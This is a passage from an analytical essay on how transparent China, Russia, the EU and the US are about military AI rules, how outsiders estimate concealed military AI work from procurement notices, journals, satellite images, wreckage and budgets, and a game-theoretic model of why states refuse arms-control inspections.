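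Pi and colleagues compare China's filing system with British rules that require central government departments to publish how their own algorithmic tools work and what they have done about the risks. A British department that fails to register a tool faces no penalty, whereas a Chinese company can lose access to the market. But the British rules let the public scrutinise the government, while the Chinese filing duty gives officials detailed files on private algorithms and doesn't cover the ones the state runs for itself.

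Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amendments add an article on AI, raise fines and extend the law further beyond China's borders. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial rules for ethics reviews of AI research. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules as turning general principles into procedures that someone can check. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but China had not enacted one by the autumn of 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the existing rules do not cover AI agents.

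### What the regulator keeps to itself

The self-assessments, keyword lists and test results stay with the CAC, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are. Pi and colleagues are also unsure whether officials can verify everything companies send them.

China publishes even less about its national security reviews. In July 2022, after a year-long review, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. It listed Didi's offences against its users' privacy in some detail. It also said that Didi's data handling had created serious risks to national security, but withheld the details on security grounds.

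The CAC publicises some of its enforcement. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the regulator may take down services that have not filed, particularly large ones, and reports that the founder of an AI service called Alien Chat is being criminally prosecuted over pornographic output. Companies can learn from cases like this what may be punished, but not how often the CAC overlooks a violation or whether it is more lenient with companies that are useful to the army.

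The CAC is also an organ of the Communist Party. Its web pages carry the names of both the state agency and the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. The state agency publishes its regulations, but Party instructions generally go directly to the officials, editors and companies who must follow them. Outsiders have learned of some censorship orders only because a recipient leaked them.

### Whether the civilian rules cover the PLA

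The scope of the generative AI measures already excludes the army, so they need no separate clause exempting it. Article 2, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers services that generate content "to the public" within China. It exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise concludes that internal research and use fall outside the measures. A targeting model built for the PLA is exempt for the same reason as a bank's in-house software. A company could file a chatbot with the CAC and sell the army a variant that appears in no register.

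Two broader laws do mention the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021 applies to data handling throughout mainland China, as DigiChina's *Translation* shows, but its Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission. The Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. Xi Jinping chairs the commission, which commands the PLA. Neither law requires the commission to publish its decisions.

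The published rules do cover the police and other security services to some extent, because China's Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies to state bodies. However, a state body need not tell people that it is processing their data if doing so would impede its duties. The body itself initially decides whether this exception applies, and people who do not know about the decision can hardly contest it.

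Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. A government that wants to control chatbots has to publish its rules, because thousands of companies need to read them in order to comply. An army can send its orders to the units concerned, so the PLA may well have rules that it has never needed to publish.

### China's statements on military AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in December 2021 in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. It asked countries to keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may cause serious harm. It also asked them not to seek "absolute military advantage".

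The Chinese document calls for human control and a means of suspension, which would rule out some weapons if China applied it to itself. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) was therefore too harsh in dismissing it as "gibberish". But the document doesn't define human control, and it has no provision for reporting or inspection. It also makes requests of "countries" rather than giving orders to Chinese units, and the Foreign Ministry, which published it, does not command the PLA.

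China was more specific the following year at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed to ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- The weapon carries a sufficient lethal charge.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
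- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a treaty ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Under the proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

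The requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics makes the ban very narrow, as some examples show:

| Weapon | All five characteristics? | Can people always stop it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic missile defence, which the crew can switch off | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| A drone that picks out tanks, with a working radio link | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| The same drone after jamming has cut the link | No, because it attacks only tanks | No | Neither |
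| A drone that kills anyone it meets, learns in unforeseen ways and can't be recalled | Yes | No | Unacceptable |

Few armies would want the drone in the last row, because it would not distinguish their own soldiers from the enemy's. China would give up almost nothing by banning it, so offering a ban is weak evidence of its intentions. The jammed drone matters far more, because jamming is a main reason to automate drones. That drone falls between China's two categories: China could not use it under its own definition of an acceptable weapon, but could if it followed only the proposed ban.

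China's proposal has some substance. It suggested a legally binding ban modelled on the ban on blinding laser weapons, and it invited more precise criteria for autonomy and learning. A narrow ban could also be a first step that most states would accept. In a later paper for members of the same treaty, China (2025) restated its support for international humanitarian law and for minimising collateral casualties.

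### What PLA regulations and writings reveal

The PLA sometimes announces that a regulation exists without releasing the text. On 9 December 2026 Xinhua's *中央军委主席习近平签署命令 发布《军队战略规划工作条例》* (2026) reported that Xi had signed new regulations on military strategic planning. The state news agency said the regulations have 10 chapters and 60 articles and take effect on 1 January 2027, and it gave a few principles. Its English notice, Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military strategic planning* (2026), leaves out even the number of articles but mentions a stronger system for supervising the plans. The PLA announced its trial outline for joint operations similarly in 2020. A rival reading a similar notice about autonomous weapons would learn that a rule existed, but probably not whether it required a person to approve each attack.

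Articles in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, offer more clues. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of them published between January 2018 and June 2026. He counted those that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in operations using AI. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the statements became somewhat more common relative to that coverage, from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 AI articles. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a December PLA Daily article on how commanders should respond to algorithms, still holds that human wisdom is irreplaceable in wartime decisions because people make value judgements and bear the ultimate responsibility.

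The Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, and nothing appears in it without authorisation. Lim therefore treats the count of articles as evidence of a position the institution has repeatedly endorsed, not of what officers privately think. Lim relied on keywords and did not read every article closely.

His category combines responsibility for an attack with approval of its target, but in battle a commander can be responsible for a drone attack without having approved the target. PLA Daily describes arrangements in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene, which matches what PLA officers told Scharre about wanting humans "on" or "above" the loop. This evidence suggests that the PLA has a norm against machines replacing commanders, but it is much weaker evidence of a norm against drones choosing their own targets.

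The Party has a political reason to keep people in charge in the PLA, because it can discipline an officer but not an algorithm. But Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings. If Lim is right, the newspaper may keep repeating the norm even as the leadership's reasons for observing it weaken.

### Who can hold a government to its own rules

A rule restrains a government when breaking it has consequences, which usually requires someone who can discover the breach and act on it. Chinese citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs. The press answers to the Party, and the National People's Congress does not hold hostile hearings on the PLA's weapons. In the United States, a federal court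 ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, though the Pentagon won in another court.

Having several independent watchdogs helps even when each is unreliable. If courts, journalists and legislators each have an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular breach, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them will. A government with only an internal inspectorate would need it to catch about two breaches in three to match that.

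Party discipline might enforce secret rules. Inspectors can question officers, search their records and detain them without waiting for a court, and an officer who ignores a secret order risks his career and his freedom. In January 2026 China announced investigations of two of its most senior officers, Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of joint staff. Lim notes that five of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. A secret order from Xi that no drone may attack without approval could well bind a Chinese unit more tightly than a published directive binds an American one.

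It may not work so well in practice. In July 2023 the PLA department that buys weapons appealed for reports of corruption going back to October 2017. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu for bribery. He had run the department for most of that period before becoming defence minister. If inspectors took years to deal with bribes in weapons procurement, they could also miss a falsified test. Officers who fear punishment also have a motive to hide failures from them.

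Discipline also binds only Xi's subordinates, and nobody in the system can stop him from dropping a rule. Rival governments worry that he would do so in a crisis, when a leader would be most tempted to lift limits on military AI. They also can't observe the discipline, so a secret rule that every Chinese unit obeys may prevent accidents without reassuring anyone abroad.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

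Russia's public AI rules are fewer and looser than China's. President Putin approved a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Since October 2023, the law has required websites that use recommendation algorithms to disclose this to users and to publish the rules those algorithms follow. Companies can get temporary exemptions from existing law to test new technology. In 2021, leading Russian firms signed a voluntary AI ethics code that covers only civilian systems.

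The most useful public document on military AI is a paper that Russia gave to the UN talks in 2023, which outlines its armed forces' concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russian diplomats accept that people should remain in control of weapons, but argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Russia's defence ministry has published no equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons, which specifies the officials who must approve them. Outsiders can therefore get some idea of Russia's official view from the paper, but can learn very little about what a drone crew in Ukraine is allowed to do.

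Russian journalists would take a serious risk in trying to find out. Since March 2022, spreading what the authorities consider knowingly false information about the armed forces has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The security service also keeps a list of military subjects that are not secret, and people who collect information on them for foreigners can be labelled "foreign agents". Even so, Russia is less closed than China in one respect, because military bloggers who support the war complain openly about the supply and performance of drones. They often reveal more about what the military does in practice than the ministry does.

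Iran approved a national AI plan in 2024, and its commanders have boasted of AI in missiles and drones, but they have not published rules for using it. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, but did not explain who controls them.

North Korea published a law in 2022 under which an attack that endangers the command system of its nuclear forces triggers a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The law does not mention AI, and outsiders do not know whether any automatic mechanism exists. Kim Jong Un's government benefits if its enemies believe one exists, because killing him would then look pointless. Closed states can be willing to publish rules that frighten their rivals, so their published rules may be a biased sample of the rules they have.

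### What the European Union and the United States publish

The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in any group of democracies, excludes military AI more explicitly than Chinese law does. Article 2(3) exempts systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A system built for an army comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or ordinary policing. Police and border agencies will register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the Act's public database.

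The EU does have some rules on military AI despite the exclusion. Its European Defence Fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people, though a member state could still build such a weapon with its own money. Some members have published national positions. In 2021, for example, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous weapons but said it would allow partly autonomous ones under conditions. In most member states, parliaments and courts can press governments to publish more, although governments keep their rules of engagement secret.

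The United States has the most detailed published rule. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon works as intended and that its operators understand it. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before development and before units receive them.

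The exceptions are also public. Defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those protecting ships from missiles, do not need the senior review, nor do some systems that use non-lethal force against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber operations. It permits autonomous weapons because the word "appropriate" leaves a great deal to judgement.

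Much less is public about how the Pentagon applies the directive. It publishes no list of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved or rejected, or of the waivers they have granted, so an outsider can read the whole procedure and still not know whether a particular drone went through it. The directive gives citizens no right to sue if officials ignore it, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. In these respects it resembles an internal PLA order.

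The main difference is Congress, which requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days, and to send them an annual report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports may be classified, but the legislators who receive them don't work for the defence secretary and can cut his budget. Chinese and Russian legislators have no comparable power in practice. The United States keeps particular decisions from the public, but China keeps the rule secret too.

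The table covers the rules and how governments apply them, not the weapons themselves.

| | Public | Partly public | Unknown to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rules for public AI services; many drafts; positions on military AI at the UN | Company filings; selected punishments; military regulations announced in summary; norms in PLA Daily | Contents of security reviews; most Party directives; PLA rules on approving attacks |
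| Russia | National strategy; recommendation rules; civilian ethics code | The armed forces' concept for AI weapons; battlefield practice described by bloggers | Units' orders on autonomous attacks; approval and testing procedures, if any |
| United States | Directive 3000.09, with its exceptions; the January 2026 AI strategy | Reports to Congress; audits; court records | Most reviews and waivers for particular weapons; classified annexes; rules of engagement |
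| European Union | AI Act and its military exclusion; limits on defence funding | Member states' military policies; police systems in the closed part of the database | Most national rules of engagement; many national security uses |

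## How outsiders estimate military AI work that a government conceals

The PLA does not publish its rules on approving attacks, and it says little about which AI systems it has. Foreign governments and researchers therefore estimate Chinese and Russian military AI work from purchase notices, journal articles, buildings, wreckage and budgets. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal more, but governments seldom publish what they learn that way, so others can't check it.

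### Why states hide some weapons and display others

A government gains by hiding a weapon if knowing how it works would let an enemy defeat it. Software that recognises American warships by their radar reflections would lose much of its value if the US Navy learned which reflections the software relied on and disguised them. A cyber weapon is even more fragile, because the target can repair the weakness that the weapon exploits.

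A government that wants to deter an enemy has reason to display its weapons, because the enemy has to know about them to be deterred. It can still hide how they work, as China did at its 2025 parade by showing drones but not their software. Governments can also exaggerate their strength. By the usual account, Soviet bombers at a Moscow air show in 1955 flew past the foreign guests, circled out of sight and flew past again, which made the fleet look much larger than it was. A government that wants to keep its neighbours calm may instead show less than it has.

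Outsiders look for the chips, data, contractors and trained users that military AI software depends on, because the software itself is easier to hide than a missile. An ICBM needs a factory, test flights and a launch site, and satellites can photograph all three. A programmer can write targeting software in an ordinary office and send it to drones already in service.

### Purchase notices

The PLA advertises for suppliers, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of its notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 that announced the winners of AI-related contracts. They first searched for Chinese keywords such as "target recognition" and "swarm". They then classified each notice as AI-related or not twice, once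 with a longer keyword list and once with a language model, and a person decided when the two results disagreed. They also used the model to extract the winner, the bidders and the price, and checked some of its work by hand.

Researchers found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI contract from the PLA. Most of the top winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the army. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, so the PLA is evidently buying AI from well beyond its traditional suppliers.

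The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total works out to roughly $270 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of what outsiders think China spends on its armed forces. Either the PLA spends very little on AI or most of its spending never appears in public notices. The notices can't show which, but McFaul and colleagues are almost certain that the notices understate total spending, because the collection contains no classified documents.

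The trend is also uncertain. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (the study gives 16). Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so a longer comparison is not possible. The rise may only mean that the PLA published a larger share of its contracts.

A second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA purchasing requests from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for better ways to find American ships and submarines, and others were for tools to make or detect deepfakes. A request about testing encryption named what was probably MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. This suggests that the PLA may hope to read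 old intercepted messages.

Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how specific the PLA's requests were, and think it published them to reach commercial companies that had never worked for it. If so, the collection is skewed towards work that such companies can do. It contains no request for a major weapons system, and many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

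The usual mistake with this method is to treat a request for a system as evidence that the PLA has it. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards doesn't give a success rate either, because one project may produce several requests and the PLA need not publish every award. The count of AI projects may also be too high, because CSET's definition includes data collection and some robots, and for some cyber projects the researchers could not tell whether the PLA was asking for AI.

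### What Chinese experts write for each other

Military journals can reveal problems that do not appear in purchase notices. The most useful study of this kind, though now partly dated, is Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People in the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. He recorded each concern, and he also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career.

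In published papers, many Chinese experts wrote that China was behind the United States in military AI. They worried about China's ability to collect and manage military data, keep communications working in a major war, and build high-end sensors. They also doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat and described the PLA's testing practices as inadequate. There is little other public evidence on how China tests military AI. After China's 2025 military parade, Pentagon officials worried that their own drones were behind China's. If experts on each side believe that the other is ahead, both governments will face calls to move faster.

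Articles can easily mislead a foreign reader about what the PLA has. Civilian authors may know nothing of secret programmes, and officers who do know may not be free to write about them. Bresnick thinks these writers were unlikely to misrepresent the technology deliberately, because they were writing for Chinese colleagues. They probably weren't trying to deceive foreigners, but an engineer who wants money for sensors has a reason to tell Chinese colleagues that the existing ones are poor. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT, so they contain little about the large language models that the PLA has since tried to buy.

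Censorship can keep a whole subject out of published sources. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, coded 52 articles from Party, state and military media published between 2017 and 2020. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command of autonomous systems, but with only limited control during battle. None suggested using AI to make up for the failings of PLA officers, yet Probasco and colleagues consider this one of the PLA's main reasons for wanting decision-support software. The PLA may have come to this view later, or writers may have been unable to publish it earlier.

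### From a satellite image to an estimate of compute

Training and running large AI models takes buildings full of chips. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei is the country's biggest developer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres around the world, published the estimate.

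The images showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers, which tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as ordinary ones. Four apparently finished buildings remained. To turn their cooling units into a figure for electrical power, they used a model that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out. Epoch AI had compared the size and number of fans on hundreds of cooling products with the heat each product can remove. It then calculates:

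IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

Next, Cottier and Bye looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning. They concluded that three buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December.

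No photograph shows which chips are inside. They inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between a sale and the chip's first use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives power figures for each stage, which make it possible to follow the whole estimate:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Power for computers if all four buildings were full | 286 megawatts |
| The same, with about 76% of racks in use, as reported for the area | 216 megawatts |
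| The three buildings already running | 170 megawatts |
| Chips in those three buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older Ascend 910B |
| Equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips | 81,000 |

Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The 910Cs therefore account for nearly 80,000 H100 equivalents of the total.

Cottier and Bye are 90 per cent confident that the true figure for Horinger lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but the estimate is still precise enough for a comparison with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as their central estimate for Horinger. At the top of the range, Horinger would still have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2.

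Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. But it tuned its model partly on the same cases it uses to check it, so the error at a new site could be larger. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. American building permits often help to catch mistakes, but permits are not available online everywhere.

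Horinger is also only one site, and Cottier and Bye estimate that it holds about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Sales are a better guide to the country as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips by that date. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, which is broadly consistent with Epoch AI's total. Neither source's estimate includes the foreign chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

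The photographs cannot show who uses the computing power. The campus probably serves many kinds of customers, which may or may not include the army. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. From an estimate like this one, analysts can work out how large a model anyone could train at Horinger, but they can learn almost nothing about the small models that guide drones.

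### Weapons recovered in Ukraine

Wreckage gives outsiders the closest look at a closed state's equipment. Engineers photograph the circuit boards, read the part numbers and manufacturing dates, and try to trace how each part reached the factory. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank in London, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. The Nvidia module in the V2U drone was discovered in a similar way.

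A drone's processor shows what the drone could do, and the date on the processor is the earliest the drone could have been built. To find out what the drone actually does, engineers need its software. If the memory survives and is not encrypted, they can copy the program and run it on test images to see whether it reacts to tanks, trucks or people. This is probably the best evidence an outsider can get about military AI, but it wouldn't reveal whether the crew had switched the function on or whether their orders required them to approve the target first.

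The sample of recovered drones is biased because a drone that hits its target usually destroys itself. Engineers see more of the drones that crashed, ran out of power or were jammed off course, and those may have worse software than the rest. The engineers' country is also often at war with the maker's, so they may publish selectively. Part numbers can mislead too. Sanctions have pushed Russia into buying components through countries that do not apply them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), so the name on a chip identifies its designer but not necessarily its seller.

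China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little PLA wreckage to examine. The nearest substitute is equipment that China exports. In May 2025, after India and Pakistan fought, Indians recovered pieces of Chinese-made PL-15 air-to-air missiles, but an export model may lack the software that the PLA keeps for itself.

### Adjusting an official budget

China publishes a total for national defence with almost no breakdown. SIPRI starts from that total and adds military spending that it thinks China funds from other budgets. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, calls this a top-down approach. For SIPRI's 2021 revision of the method, *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) used Chinese and English sources to find spending outside the defence budget. It estimated total military spending for 2019 at 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion),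 compared with the official figure of about 1,200 billion ($175 billion).

The difference came from five additions, which Modern Diplomacy's *China’s military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021) puts at 448 billion yuan in total:

- the Coast Guard
- the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force
- payments to demobilised and retired soldiers
- extra research, development and testing
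- extra military construction

Tian and Su also removed some items, such as arms imports, which they thought the official budget now covered. Their result was 142 billion yuan, or 8 per cent, lower than SIPRI's old estimate for the same year. An outside estimate can therefore fall because the method changed, even if the army's spending did not.

Much of the disagreement between estimates of China's military spending is about what to count. A writer in The Asan Forum finds it puzzling that SIPRI includes the People's Armed Police. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* lists further items that the official figure leaves out, including parts of the space programme. The Lowy Institute in Sydney collected estimates for 2024 that ranged from about $235 billion to $450 billion, and a figure of $700 billion had circulated in the US Senate, so Americans can find a figure to support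 either a larger or a smaller defence budget.

Estimates of spending growth are more reliable than estimates of total spending, provided that the hidden share stays roughly constant. SIPRI estimates that Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $336 billion, and by 62 per cent from 2016 to 2025, or about 5.5 per cent a year. That annual rate is still well below Wallace's threshold for an arms race, so the hidden items that SIPRI adds don't change the earlier conclusion.

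Budgets are the weakest of these methods for estimating AI work in particular. Much of the AI money would be in military research, and Tian and Su call that part of their own estimate "highly uncertain". Outsiders have a fair idea of Russia's total military spending, but they can learn even less about particular programmes from its budget. SIPRI estimates that a category named "classified residual" took up about 79 per cent of Russia's defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

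### How access has narrowed

Bresnick used a 30 March 2023 copy of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's main academic database. Two days later the database cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks, though most journals stayed available. Around the same time, Wind, a supplier of financial and corporate data, and company registries such as Qichacha limited what users abroad could see. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July. It covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define, so anyone in China who compiles public records for foreigners takes a risk.

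The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank studies based on Chinese public records, including CSET's, had helped to prompt these restrictions. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use PLA procurement documents to argue for tighter American chip controls. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that such documents were helping a rival. The PLA requests behind CSET's 2026 study are also no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily check the quotations.

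The PLA publishes procurement notices to find new suppliers, so hiding all of them would make suppliers harder to find. It could, however, show them only to registered Chinese companies. If researchers find fewer AI notices from 2025 or 2026, they will not know whether the PLA bought less AI or hid more notices.

### What a contract, a parade or silence can prove

A contract shows that someone in the PLA wanted a system and agreed to pay for it. Before the system can affect a war, the supplier has to make it work, a unit has to receive it and learn to use it, and it has to keep working against an enemy who jams and deceives it. Projects can fail at any stage, and the bribery cases in the PLA's procurement department suggest that corrupt officials may also accept products that do not work.

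A military parade shows outsiders little about a drone's hardware and even less about its software. Engineers can learn something about the drone's range from its shape and engines, but a government that wants to deter its rivals would display the drone whether its software was excellent or unfinished.

Several kinds of evidence together can be much stronger than any one alone. For example, the PLA might request a system for tracking ships, a company might win the contract and then receive a second, larger order, and a military newspaper might later describe sailors training with the system. Any one of these could be a bluff or part of a failed experiment. But armies rarely reorder something useless, and faking all four would take a good deal of effort.

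Silence is sometimes evidence too, especially when it follows open discussion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. His inference depended on knowing what American physicists had published before, and outsiders have no such baseline for a programme that was secret from the start.

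As with unpublished rules, finding nothing means little when outsiders were unlikely to find anything. Suppose analysts think there is a 40 per cent chance that a closed state has given its drones secret software to attack without approval. The state hides such work so well that a thorough search would uncover it only one time in ten. Now imagine 100 cases like this:

- The software exists in 40 of them, and the search finds it in 4.
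- That leaves 96 cases in which the search finds nothing: 36 where the software exists and 60 where it does not.
- The probability that it exists, given that the search found nothing, is 36/96, or 37.5 per cent.

The search lowered the estimate by only two and a half percentage points. The estimate would fall to about 6 per cent if satellites found nothing when looking for a missile base that they would detect nine times in ten. This is roughly why better satellite coverage did so much to correct estimates of the missile gap.

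Repeated searches are weaker evidence when they rely on the same sources. If ten teams looked for the drone software and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding it, ten failures would lower the probability that it exists to about 19 per cent. But the teams would probably read the same journals and purchase notices. If one classification order keeps the software out of all of them, ten failures are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 37.5 per cent. Lowering it much further would take evidence that the order does not control, such as a crashed drone, a defector or an inspection.

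## Why a state may refuse the inspections that would end a race

An inspection could reveal things about a secretive state's weapons that satellite images and purchase notices don't. If China let American engineers test the software in its drones, the United States would have less reason to prepare for the worst, and both countries could buy fewer drones. States have rarely made such agreements, even though the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016.

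Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which the information that proves a state is keeping an agreement may also help its rival to attack or outbuild it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival look.

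### Who arms and who watches

In one model, state X watches state Y, which could arm. The two states disagree over something valuable, such as territory, and divide it again in each period.

1. X either acts against Y or offers it a share. Acting could mean an invasion, sanctions, help for a coup or a build-up of X's own, and it ends the game.
2. Y decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
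3. If Y accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new arms. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, X may or may not find out that Y tried.

X can always use unilateral monitoring, meaning satellites, spies and other methods that don't need Y's consent, but it can use cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, only when Y is open. X can miss an attempt by Y to arm but never raises a false alarm.

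Without a deal, Y stays closed and tries to arm, and X either tolerates this or responds. Y's secrecy protects its chances in a conflict rather than hiding its intention to arm, which X already assumes. Even a state with no secret programme therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out.

In a deal, Y agrees not to arm and X offers it a larger share in return. If X catches Y cheating, both go back to what they would have done without the deal. A deal that relies on unilateral monitoring is possible only if

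δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean:

- δ is the value of next period's results relative to this period's.
- λ is the probability that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the probability that X detects an attempt that has failed so far.
- S is the surplus, the value that both sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict.
- k is what one period's attempt costs Y.
- W is what Y could expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
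- V is what Y gets if the deal collapses before it has them.

The left side is the most that Y can lose by cheating. X can reward Y with up to the whole surplus. Y loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and X detects it. The right side is what Y expects to gain from new arms, minus their cost.

### How much detection a deal needs

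Suppose δ is 0.9, so the disputed issues are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, over all periods. If a conflict would leave X with 5 and Y with 3, it would destroy the other 2, so S = 2. If new arms would raise Y's 3 to 9, then W − V = 6. Let k be 0.1.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Left side | Right side | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 + 1.44τ | 0.98 | at least 0.43 |
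| 0.3 | 0.54 + 1.26τ | 1.52 | at least 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 + 1.08τ | 2.06 | impossible |

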